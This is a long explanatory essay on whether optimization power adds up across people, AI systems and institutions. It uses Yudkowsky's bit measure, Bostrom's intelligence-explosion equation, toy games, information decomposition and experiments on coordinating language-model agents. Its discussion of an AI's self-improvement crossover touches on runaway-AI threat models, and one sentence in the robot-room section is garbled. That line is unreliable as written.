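# Does optimization power add up across agents, subsystems and institutions?

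## What is optimization power, and why would anyone add it up?

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process steers the world toward outcomes that it ranks highly. The process can be a person, a company, a computer program or natural selection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the phrase a mathematical definition in 2008, and it is now common in arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of those arguments treat optimization power as a quantity that can be summed across the researchers in a laboratory, the AI system they are building and the rest of the world. Whether that sum is meaningful depends on how optimization power is defined and how the contributions interact.

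At the peak of Boeing's 777 airliner programme, some 4,200 Boeing engineers worked on it, and about 20,000 more worked at 545 supplier companies, according to Design News (1996). The finished aircraft had about three million parts. Glende (1997), the project's chief engineer for systems, wrote in *The Boeing 777* that growing complexity and specialization result in "no single person understanding all aspects of the development task". The firm achieved a goal that none of its engineers could have achieved alone, which raises the question of whether its optimization power was the sum of theirs.

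The same case gives some reason for doubt. On earlier aircraft, Boeing's designers finished their drawings before passing them to manufacturing, which often found that the parts did not fit. For the 777, Boeing put designers, factory planners, buyers and often airline staff together in 238 teams, all working from one digital model of the aircraft. Glende reports 60 to 90 percent fewer design changes and fitting problems than on the earlier 767. Glende had helped to run the 777 programme, so this is not an independent assessment. Boeing also introduced the teams and the software together, so the figure can't separate their effects. But either way, the gain came from how the engineers' work fitted together, and adding up each engineer's optimization power separately leaves that out.

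### Yudkowsky's measure

The definition in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) takes four steps. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best; this is the preference ordering. Choose a probability distribution that describes how likely each outcome would be without the optimizer; this is the baseline. Find the baseline probability of getting the actual outcome or anything ranked at least as high. Then take the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, which gives a number of bits:

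optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes with no ties in the ranking, and the optimizer brings about the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1/4, and the optimizer has exerted 2 bits. The best outcome would have taken 3 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the probability, so 20 bits corresponds to a chance of about one in a million. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because ordinary achievements are extremely improbable by this standard. In Yudkowsky's example, producing a play to match Shakespeare by shuffling letters at random would take far more than a trillion attempts.

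Optimization power can be measured only against a ranking of outcomes. If the ranking of the eight outcomes is reversed, the same event becomes seventh best and is worth about 0.2 bits. This matters when several people are involved, because they may rank outcomes differently. Lyle Eveland, who directed manufacturing for the 777, told Design News that the managers at the early planning meetings each thought their own specialty was the most important. An engineer who cares only about weight might produce a very light bracket that is worth many bits by that engineer's ranking but nothing by Boeing's if it blocks a duct. Adding the engineer's bits to a colleague's would then be like adding prices in two currencies with no exchange rate.

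Some systems have no consistent ranking of outcomes, so the measure doesn't apply to them. Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008) describes a population in which gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, so the population cycles without making progress. If a ranking exists but nobody has written it down, an observer has to infer it from some of the evidence and test it on the rest. Otherwise, any string of thirty coin flips could count as the success of a mind that wanted exactly that string.

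The baseline matters just as much, and the two posts don't fully specify it. *Optimization* suggests counting possible states. A car has roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them make a car, so any working car embodies an enormous number of bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* says the baseline gives the probabilities "in the absence of optimization". These two baselines give very different results for the 777. Compared with a random arrangement of atoms, Boeing's result is extremely improbable, but a wheelbarrow would be too. Compared with the world of the early 1990s without Boeing's project, it is much less improbable, because Airbus and McDonnell Douglas had aircraft of similar size on the way and the airlines would have bought those.

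For questions about who contributed what, the baseline has to be the distribution over outcomes that would hold if the optimizer in question did not act. That choice makes adding harder, though. The baseline for Boeing is a world without Boeing's programme. The baseline for one Boeing engineer is a world in which thousands of colleagues still come to work and one of them probably takes over the vacant desk. The bits of the firm and the bits of the engineer are improbabilities under different distributions, and nothing guarantees that they line up. (When they do is a mathematical question, with proofs on both sides of the line.)

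The measure also ignores the time and resources an optimizer uses. As a commenter under *Optimization* pointed out, if these don't count, the "best" algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky accepts this and reserves the word "intelligence" for optimization power divided by the resources used. For most real problems, nobody can calculate optimization power. Yudkowsky offers it as a standard to reason with, much as people reason about ideal probability without computing it. No one has ever worked out the bits in an airliner, and a claim that such bits "add up" concerns the structure of the quantity, not anyone's measurements.

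### Outcome, capacity and effort

Writers use "optimization power" for at least three different things: how improbable an outcome was beforehand, how much effort went into it, and how much the optimizer could achieve. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and somebody who wants it on forces it on. That outcome had a baseline probability of one half, so it is worth one bit. If a thousand people push the same switch together, the outcome is still worth one bit, but the effort is up to a thousand times as great. Their capacity is greater than this outcome required, because they could instead have set a thousand separate switches, a result with a baseline probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

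Yudkowsky's formula scores outcomes, but his essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes a mind's power as a capacity, the ability to hit small targets in a large search space. An agent can reach a good outcome by luck without having this capacity, or have it and not use it. Some recent formal work starts from the capacity. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents an agent's optimizing power by a single non-negative number k. At k = 0 the agent leaves the initial distribution over world states unchanged; as k grows without limit, probability concentrates on states to which the agent's value function gives high scores. These conditions fix the two ends of a scale, but they don't cover two agents with powers j and k who work on the same problem, and there is no reason to assume that the pair behaves like one agent with power j + k.

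Capacity also depends on position. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely things. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a president can do a great deal because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and that very little of this ability comes from the president's own brain. If so, much of what looks like an individual's optimization power already belongs to a group, and a sum that lists the president and the civil servants separately may count the same power twice.

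When people speak of "applying" optimization power, or optimization pressure, to a problem, they usually mean effort, which is an input. *Optimization* illustrates this with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that managers should count a programmer's lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. Even specialists confuse power with effort. One reader who returned to Yudkowsky's post admitted to having been "thinking sloppily about power vs effort for years". Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, uses "optimization power" for another quantity, the amount of optimization per unit of time, and notes in its wiki that the terminology has not settled.

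### Bostrom's sum

The best-known addition of optimization power concerns effort. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide audience, asks how fast an AI system might improve once it reaches roughly human level. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, takes optimization power to mean the "quality-weighted design effort" that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so that a given effort yields less. Then:

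rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The effort comes from three places, and Bostrom writes the total as a plain sum:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

The terms are the AI's work on itself, the work of the team building it, and whatever the rest of the world contributes, O(world), for instance through better chips. Only effort directed at this system counts. According to a note in the book, a project in complete isolation therefore has an O(world) of about zero, even though its computers, concepts and educated staff are the product of centuries of other people's work. Yudkowsky drew the boundary much wider in a comment under *Optimization*, where he wrote that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science" as well as a crew of humans. Neither boundary is wrong, but the total and each share in it depend on which one a writer chooses.

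Bostrom's argument depends on the crossover, his name for the moment when the system's own contribution exceeds the other two combined. From then on, gains in intelligence strongly increase the effort that produces further gains. In one illustration, outside effort is constant and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence, so intelligence initially doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI's effort equals the outside effort, which doubles the total. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and growth in the model becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover.

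In this model, the explosion comes from the feedback, and adding the two terms affects how fast it happens. If we replace the sum with the larger of the two terms, as if the AI's work made the humans' work redundant once it overtook theirs, the same equation puts the next doubling at 13 months and the runaway at about 26. A rule in which extra contributors got in each other's way could weaken the predicted explosion more, and so could a less favorable recalcitrance curve.

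Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its terms. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a critique on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls his definition empty because it explains optimization power only through equally vague terms. That is a little harsh, as "quality-weighted design effort" does convey something. But although hours of work are easy to add, weighting them by quality requires deciding how much an engineer's hour is worth, and on a project like the 777 that depends on what the other engineers did that week. If the weights already reflect the whole team, the sum is correct by construction and explains nothing; otherwise, it may be wrong.

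*Superintelligence* itself gives grounds for this worry. In the chapter before the equation, Bostrom notes that groups excel at problems that split into parts which people can solve in parallel and check independently, and he doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could have written *In Search of Lost Time*. He adds in a note that running more copies of a program raises collective intelligence to some degree, but that the copies need to coordinate to get the full benefit.

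### Three meanings of "it adds up"

The claim that optimization power adds up across a group can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The strictest claim is that the total equals the sum of the parts. A whole that falls short of the sum is subadditive, and one that exceeds it is superadditive. The 777 could well be both, depending on the comparison. Its 4,200 engineers probably achieved far more together than they could have working separately, but less than they would have if no two of them had ever designed clashing parts.

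A different claim is that the group has a strength of its own, so one can sensibly treat it as a single optimizer. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats a team of humans building a house this way, as a physical optimization process in the same broad family as a computer program solving a problem. This doesn't imply that the members' strengths add up to the team's, because one can measure how reliably the team gets houses built without assigning a share to each member.

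The claim that more members means more strength can hold where the arithmetical claim fails. In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky separates an optimizer's resources from its efficiency, a curve relating investment to the search power it produces. For natural selection he guesses, without doing the mathematics, that under certain conditions the speed of adaptation grows with the logarithm of the population, up to a ceiling. On that guess, doubling a population of a thousand does increase optimization, but it speeds adaptation by only about a tenth. Some groups presumably get weaker with each new member, as a committee might once it is too large, but still have a strength of their own.

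Three well-known arguments about AI rely on these claims. Bostrom's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion driven by pooled effort uses the arithmetical claim, although a weaker rule for combining efforts might support it nearly as well. The argument that corporations are already superintelligences assumes that a firm has optimization power of its own, and that this power keeps growing with the number of employees until it far exceeds any individual's. The argument that many rival AIs would be safer than one assumes that optimization power has a direction as well as a size, and that the sizes subtract when the directions are opposed.

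## When do bits of optimization add?

A small example can test the arithmetical claim. Suppose agent A chooses a value x and agent B chooses a value y. Each prefers higher values, and raising x or y never makes the outcome worse in their joint ranking. In the baseline, x and y are independent.

Write a for the baseline probability of a value at least as good as the x that A achieved, and b for the same probability for B. A has then exerted −log₂ a bits and B has exerted −log₂ b. Because x and y are independent, the chance that both would turn out at least this good is ab. Every pair that is at least as good on both counts is also at least as good jointly, and some other pairs may be too. So the baseline probability J of doing at least this well jointly is ab or more, and

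−log₂ J ≤ −log₂ a − log₂ b

The joint bits are at most the sum, and the same argument works for any number of agents.

Now suppose each agent picks a whole number from 1 to 8, with all eight equally likely in the baseline, and the goal is a high total. Both pick 7. Two of the eight numbers are at least that high, so each agent has 2 bits. But six of the 64 possible pairs total 14 or more, so together the agents have log₂(64/6) ≈ 3.4 bits, not 4. The joint figure is 0.6 bits lower because it also counts the pairs (6, 8) and (8, 6), in which one agent does worse than 7 and the other makes up for it. If both agents pick 8, no other pair does as well, so the bits add exactly to 3 + 3 = 6.

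The shortfall can be much larger. If A reaches 8 while B gets 1, A has 3 bits and B has none, but 36 of the 64 pairs have a total of at least 9, so the joint figure is only 0.8 bits. Alex Altair, a researcher on the theory of agents, notes the same pattern for coin flips in a *draft introduction to optimization* (2023). If the goal is many heads, N heads from N coins is N bits, but any smaller number n of heads is less than n bits. Nine heads out of ten come to about 6.5 bits and five out of ten to about 0.7. The loss doesn't average out in a large team either. If everyone in the number game reaches 7, each member individually scores 2 bits, but the joint figure per person falls toward about 1 bit as the team grows.

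Counting only the pairs that are at least as good in both components would restore exact addition. But then (6, 8) and (7, 7) could not be compared, and Altair's framework requires any two states to be comparable, because otherwise it is unclear whether the optimizer should get credit for getting past one of them. A group that will trade one member's result against another's will therefore usually have fewer bits than the sum of its members' scores.

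The inequality also depends on both of its assumptions. Suppose each of two switches is on half the time in the baseline, but competition for power means that both are on only one time in eight. Turning on either switch is worth 1 bit, and turning on both is worth 3. Or suppose the two numbers have to total exactly 9, and the agents pick 7 and 2. If we still score each agent by how high its number is, A has 2 bits and B has 0.2. But the baseline probability of a total of 9 is 8 in 64, so reaching it is worth 3 bits. Success here depends on how the numbers fit together, as it did with the parts of the 777, and scoring each number separately misses this.

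### What each agent achieves alone

So far each agent's score has depended only on its own number. The answer changes if we instead score each agent by what it achieves acting alone, while the other's number stays random.

Suppose the agents succeed only if both pick 8. If both pick at random, they succeed with probability 1/64, so success counts as 6 bits and failure as zero. If A picks 8 and B picks at random, they succeed one time in eight, for an average of 0.75 bits. The same is true if B picks 8 and A picks at random. If both pick 8, they get 6 bits, which is four times the 1.5 bits from adding their separate results.

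Now suppose that success requires only one 8. Random picks succeed in 15 of the 64 cases, so guaranteeing success counts as 2.1 bits of optimization. Either agent can guarantee it alone, and the two together can't do better, so their joint optimization is also 2.1 bits, half the sum of their individual figures.

A third rule scores each agent by what it adds when the other already has an 8. The table gives the scores for A and B under each rule.

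| | Both must pick 8 | One 8 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the agent's own number | 3 + 3 | 3 + 3 |
| Expected bits if the other picks at random | 0.75 + 0.75 | 2.1 + 2.1 |
| Bits if the other already has an 8 | 3 + 3 | 0 + 0 |
| Joint bits | 6 | 2.1 |

The agents and their choices are the same throughout, yet the sum ranges from 1.5 to 6 bits in one column and from 0 to 6 in the other. A manager deciding whether to keep both of two good workers should look at what each adds when the other is there, while a manager who can afford only one needs to know what each achieves alone. So a claim that a team's optimization power exceeds the sum of its members' has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to score the members.

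Altair's draft defines the relative optimization between two states as the bits of the later state minus the bits of the earlier one. These scores always add if the baseline stays the same, because the bits of the middle state cancel. For example, if A moves the world from the fifth best of eight states to the third best, and B then moves it to the best, A gets 0.74 bits and B gets 1.58, which add up to the 2.32 bits between the starting point and the end.

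The problem is that Altair scores each state only by its rank, not by what the state is likely to lead to. In one of the draft's examples, a rocket on another planet is meant to bring a soil sample back to Earth. A state in which the sample is in the rocket before launch scores no higher than one in which the rocket has exploded. In the game where both agents must pick 8, the world is still in a failed state after the first agent moves, so that agent gets 0 bits and the second gets all 6. If they swap places, they swap scores. If they move at the same time, there is no intermediate state to measure.

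### The baseline for several agents

All these examples treat an absent agent as one that picks at random. Altair had already found absence hard to define for a single optimizer. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) asks what it means to describe the world without the optimizer. The optimizer's matter might be gone, or present but inactive, or the optimizer might never have existed. A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. This has the advantage of separating optimization from physical strength, so a paralyzed person doesn't score lower just because their brain signals can't raise an arm. Altair objected that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still.

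That objection is more serious for a team. Random drawings from one engineer could have ruined an airliner that thousands of others had designed well. If the baseline is random drawings, every engineer who refrained from sabotage could therefore claim credit for most of the aircraft. If the baseline is instead inaction, and an absent agent's number stays at 1, the baseline probability of getting an 8 is zero, so anyone who picks 8 has exerted infinitely many bits.

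Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) dispute the same point. One imagines a robot that tidies a room. If the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot has exerted 11 bits of optimization. A critic replies that such probabilities exist only in somebody's mind, and that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". The defender of the robot example suggests setting up the same messy room twice, putting the robot in only one of them, and comparing the results.

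I would be a good answer if only one robot were involved.

With two robots, the experiment needs four rooms: one with neither robot, one for each robot alone, and one with both. With ten robots, it needs 1,024 rooms. If either of two robots can do the whole job, each scores 11 bits alone, and the pair also scores 11 bits. Each scores 0 bits against a baseline in which the other is already working.

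*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) instead suggests the convention of choosing one reference agent, which may simply do nothing, and measuring how much better or worse every other agent performs than the reference agent. This makes scores comparable, but someone still has to decide whether to replace one member of a team with the reference agent or all of them.

The choice of baseline matters even more when agents are rivals. Suppose A and B rank eight equally likely outcomes in opposite orders and settle on a compromise that is fourth best for A and fifth best for B. A scores 1 bit and B scores 0.68. They would have scored the same if neither had tried and this outcome had occurred by chance. A random outcome would give each an average of 1.09 bits, so both scored less than they could expect from doing nothing.

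These scores don't cancel, because Yudkowsky's bits are never negative. If A wins outright, the two scores are 3 and 0, so adding them credits the pair with more optimization than if they had compromised. For the same reason, adding scores credits people who do nothing. A thousand idle people, each with a random number, would total about 1,090 bits. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) partly fixes this with "counterfactual optimization", which subtracts the average that the system would reach by default, so that idle people average zero.

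If the baseline for A's score includes its rival, B, a stronger B raises A's score even when the outcome stays the same. Suppose that B, if unopposed, would get one of its four favorite outcomes 31 times out of 32. Those are A's four least favorite, so without A the chance of an outcome at least as good for A as the compromise is 1 in 32, and A's score rises from 1 bit to 5. If A would have been just as dominant without B, B can score 5 bits too. The two scores then add up to 10 bits, for a compromise among eight outcomes.

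### The search for a better measure

Bits depend only on how outcomes rank, which can make them misleading when an optimizer takes chances. Dovetail's wiki page *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that an ordering shows whether a system is moving upward, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize usually takes more structure, such as probabilities or a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Averaging bits supplies some of that structure, but it can score a gamble above a sure outcome with higher expected utility. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, an agent that always gets the 3 scores 0.58 bits. An agent that gets 0 or 4 on a coin flip averages 0.79 bits, though its expected utility is only 2.

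Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a better measure in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). Their model was Claude Shannon's theory of information, which put a vague idea on a consistent scale. One measure they tried was the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility counted upward from the worst outcome. But adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push this score as close to zero as one likes.

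Another approach, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, translates a utility function into a probability distribution. Maximizing expected utility then amounts to minimizing cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe the outcomes in a code based on that distribution. But each extra bit is just an extra unit of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits without changing what an agent prefers.

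MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then listed the properties they wanted in a measure. It should vary continuously. It should stay the same if someone multiplies all utilities by a positive constant or adds a constant to them. It should be zero when expected utility hasn't changed, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. If an agent chooses at random between two actions, its score should be the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their probabilities. Finally, and informally, the measure should be interesting and not weird.

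They proved that the six formal conditions hold only for expected utility itself, with its zero at the baseline and some choice of unit. The simplest example is

(expected utility achieved − expected utility in the baseline) / (utility difference between two fixed outcomes)

which they did not find interesting. A subtler choice of unit might still produce something useful, but they took the result as fairly strong evidence against it.

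Under this measure, whether contributions add depends on whether the goal's value is a sum of separate parts. If utility is the total in the number game, each agent that raises its number from an average of 4.5 to 7 contributes 2.5 points, and together they contribute 5. These contributions add exactly, although the bits didn't. If utility is 1 for a pair of 8s and 0 for anything else, each agent alone raises it by 0.11, but both together raise it by 0.98, far more than the sum of 0.22.

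The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about mixtures. His measure starts from disturbance, which is how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes from the baseline, for better or worse. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count. A matching term covers cases where expected utility falls. The measure meets the other five formal conditions.

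It doesn't make optimizers additive, though. With Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how two distributions differ, the disturbances of independent parts add. If the parts' utilities also add, combining each agent's smallest disturbance achieves the joint result, but a smaller joint disturbance may achieve it too. For example, if A has done everything and B nothing, a smaller shift in both their numbers would have gained the same total utility. The joint figure is therefore again at most the sum of the individual figures.

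Shannon required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought a similar condition for optimization would be natural and a promising direction for further work, but they never formulated one. They listed requirements for a single act of optimization and left sequences of acts to others.

A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does propose an interaction term. It is modeled on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In the notation used above, the term is the baseline average of

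log₂ (J / ab)

For any particular outcome, this quantity is the sum of the separate bits minus the joint bits. When both agents reach 7, it is log₂(6/4), the missing 0.6 bits. It is zero when the bits add, positive when the joint bits are fewer than the sum, and negative when they are more. It is a useful name for the gap, but calculating it requires already knowing the joint bits.

Wentworth had meanwhile used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure optimization without ranking outcomes. If a marble could be in any of 16 slots and someone tips the box so that the marble must be in one of four, that is 2 bits of optimization. Wentworth proved in 2022 that the bits applied to a distant target can't exceed the bits applied to the optimizer's direct outputs, as long as only the optimizer differs from the baseline.

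For two agents whose outputs are independent in the baseline, a standard identity gives the combined bits at the outputs as A's bits plus B's bits plus the mutual information between their outputs. If the agents act independently, the mutual information is zero and their bits add exactly. The sum is then an upper limit on their joint effect on anything further downstream. Suppose instead that each agent picks one of eight numbers, and they agree to pick the same one, chosen at random. Each agent's picks look just like the baseline and score zero bits, but the pair can land on only 8 of the 64 combinations, which is 3 bits, all from coordination. This measure ignores whether a change is good, so a harmful change may score as highly as a useful one.

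### Laying optimizers end to end

The sum of two measurements may not measure anything. On the Mohs scale of hardness, the number for diamond is the sum of the numbers for topaz and gypsum, but diamond's hardness is not in any sense the sum of theirs. Two objects at 2 degrees Celsius don't have a combined temperature of 4 degrees. These examples come from *The Sum of Well-Being*, in which the philosopher Jacob Nebel asks whether it makes sense to add up the well-being of different people. His test, which comes from measurement theory, works just as well for optimizers.

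Lengths add because laying two rods end to end is a natural way to combine them. Measurement theorists call this concatenation, and five conditions have to hold. Any two rods must be comparable in length. If one rod is at least as long as a second, and the second at least as long as a third, the first must be at least as long as the third. When three or more rods are combined, how they are grouped must not affect the total length. Attaching the same rod to two others must never change which of them is longer. And no rod may be infinitely longer than another. When all five hold, we can assign each rod a number so that a combined rod's number is the sum of its parts' numbers, and only the unit is left to choose.

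Achievements on separate tasks can pass this test. If two tasks have independent baselines, and the combined achievement is doing at least this well on both, the probabilities multiply, so the bits add. An achievement that was certain anyway contributes zero bits. The total measures what was achieved, not the strength of whoever achieved it. Yudkowsky discusses a version of this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, using IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. The machine has to optimize anew in each game, but its programmers built it only once. A thousand games contain a thousand times the bits of one, even though the program gets no stronger.

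Optimizers working on the same task can fail the test. In the game where the goal is a high total, suppose that A and C both control the first number and B controls the second. Alone, each can set its number to 8 and expect about 2.8 bits, so A and B are equally strong. A and C together still expect only 2.8 bits because they control the same number, while B and C control both numbers and get 6 bits. Adding the same optimizer to two equally strong ones has made one pair much stronger than the other, whereas adding the same rod to two rods of equal length always gives equal totals.

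Three copies of A that all control the same number are exactly as powerful as one copy, so their bits of optimization don't add the way lengths do. When we call one rod three times as long as another, we mean that it matches three copies of the other laid end to end.

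## Can credit for a joint result be divided among those who produced it?

If two people's separate scores don't add up to their joint score, their contributions may overlap, or depend on each other, or both. Information theory has a way to tell these apart. It starts from mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin under a cup carries one bit of uncertainty. A report from someone who has peeked removes the whole bit, so the mutual information between the report and the coin is one bit. A report from someone who is guessing removes nothing, so the mutual information is zero. (These are bits of uncertainty removed, not Yudkowsky's bits of improbable success, and the difference will matter.)

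Suppose two sources, A and B, both tell us something about a target. We can measure what A reveals, what B reveals and what they reveal together, but those three numbers don't show whether A and B reveal the same thing. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the joint information into four parts, a method known as partial information decomposition:

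joint information = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either of two sources, A or B, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. A alone provides the redundant information plus the information unique to A, and likewise for B. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two letters. The information is redundant if both letters contain the same message, and synergistic if one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it.

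### Three cases with coins

Let A and B be fair coins that land on 0 or 1. In the XOR case, they are independent, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Seeing one coin leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each coin alone provides 0 bits of information about it. Together they determine the target and provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

In the copy case, coin B always shows the same value as coin A, and the target is that value. Either coin alone provides 1 bit, and the two together also provide only 1 bit, so adding the separate figures would count the same bit twice.

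In the AND case, the coins are independent again and the target is 1 only if both are 1. That happens a quarter of the time, so the target's uncertainty is 0.81 bits. If A is 0, the target must be 0. If A is 1, the target equals B, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, half a bit remains after seeing A, so A alone provides 0.31 bits. B alone provides the same, and together they provide all 0.81.

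Splitting the 0.81 bits requires one more definition, because there are four unknown parts and only three equations. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B provide about each outcome of the target, averaged over outcomes. In the AND case the two coins always provide equal amounts, so the redundancy is 0.31 bits, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

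| Bits | A alone | B alone | Together | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |

Even independent coins can overlap. As Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reconsidering unique information*, if both land on 0, either one is enough to show that the target is 0.

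The joint information minus the sum of the separate figures always equals synergy minus redundancy. When synergy and redundancy are equal, the separate figures add up exactly to the joint information, even if the contributions weren't separate. Suppose two people both see one coin, each also sees a private coin, and the target records the shared coin and whether the private coins match. Each person alone provides 1 bit, about the shared coin, and together they provide 2. The sum is exact, but each person alone provides the same bit, and the other bit is available only when they combine what they saw.

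### Why the parts are in dispute

Suppose that A and B are independent coins and the target lists both. Most people would say that each coin contributes its own bit. Williams and Beer's measure instead gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and nothing unique, as in the example with the shared coin, because it compares how much each source reveals and ignores what the information is about. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposes a measure that puts the redundancy here at zero and agrees with the original on XOR and AND. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best.

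With three or more sources, Williams and Beer's axioms and a ban on negative parts are incompatible with the assumption that independent sources have no redundancy about a target that just lists them. Rauh and colleagues prove this with two independent coins and a third that shows whether the first two differ. The target is the values of all three. Any two coins determine the third, so the total information is 2 bits. Any two coins are also independent, so the assumption rules out redundancy between them. But the value of each coin is available both from that coin and from the other two combined, which makes one bit of redundancy between the coin and the pair. There are three such bits in a total of two, so some other part would have to be −1 bit.

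Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, found a conflict that remains even without the assumption about independent sources. Ordinary mutual information is never negative, it doesn't change if someone relabels the outcomes, and the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other once the first is known. No decomposition can extend all three properties to the parts it divides the information into. They also show that the conflict Rauh and colleagues found arises whenever there are three or more sources.

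In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) give an explicit formula for two sources that satisfies every axiom on their list. For three sources, they construct two systems with identical parts and different totals. One is the three-coin system above, whose total is 2 bits. The other has three separate sets of such coins. Each source holds one coin from every set, and the target consists of source 1's coin from one set, source 2's from another and source 3's from the last. In both systems, each of the target's three values is available from one source alone or from the other two together. But in the larger system the three values are independent, so the total is 3 bits. In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) reach the same conclusion without relying on any axioms. So for a team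 of three or more, even a complete account of which members can supply which amounts doesn't determine how much the team supplies.

One way to keep every part at zero or above is to measure overlap and combined information separately, as *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) does. The parts then no longer have to sum to the whole.

### Synergy among language-model agents

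People often describe teams of AI agents as "more than the sum of their parts." In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that anyone who makes this claim should have to show synergistic information about the outcome. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had already looked for synergy in groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

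Each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to total a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know how many of them there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond identically, the total changes by a multiple of ten and tends to swing back and forth past the target. To hit the target, some agents have to adjust differently from others.

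Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind condition added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

To look for synergy, Riedl classified each guess as high or low relative to an equal share of the target. One test uses two agents' current guesses as the sources and their next two guesses as the target. It calculates synergy with Williams and Beer's measure, then takes the median over all pairs in the group. Testing only pairs keeps the calculation manageable, because two sources have four parts, three have 18, and six have nearly eight million. Another test checks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better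 than the sum of the predictions from individual guesses. Short records inflate estimates of information, so Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled records, in which the coordination between agents over time is disrupted.

On the pair test, about 32 percent of groups showed significant synergy, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The share was 37 percent in the plain condition, 44 percent with personas and 18 percent in the theory-of-mind condition. On the group-error test, 3.5 percent of groups passed when tested individually, fewer than expected by chance, but tests that pooled the groups were positive in all three conditions.

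The theory-of-mind prompt clearly affected coordination. With it, the guesses of three agents together carried information about the group's next error, while in the other two conditions they carried essentially none. But a third agent's guesses added no information beyond that in the best pair's. Riedl concludes that these agents were mostly aligning with the same group-level feedback, so their information was redundant.

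Success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own. Groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014), which Riedl takes as a sign that teams need a common goal as well as different roles. That is plausible, and Riedl cites similar findings for human groups, but the evidence here is one statistical interaction in one game. The theory-of-mind prompt may have improved success by raising synergy, but the estimated effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

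The comparison between prompts also depends on the method of analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple time trends, synergy appeared in the plain and persona conditions but not in the theory-of-mind condition. When he used a stricter baseline of simulated agents that each keep halving the range, synergy appeared only in the theory-of-mind condition. Riedl considers the stricter baseline more relevant. Even so, the finding that some groups have some synergy is much better supported than any ranking of the three prompts.

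Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, solved at most 14 percent of its games in any condition, while the other three solved between 51 and 75 percent. With three of the four models, groups with only personas solved their games more often than groups that also tried to anticipate one another.

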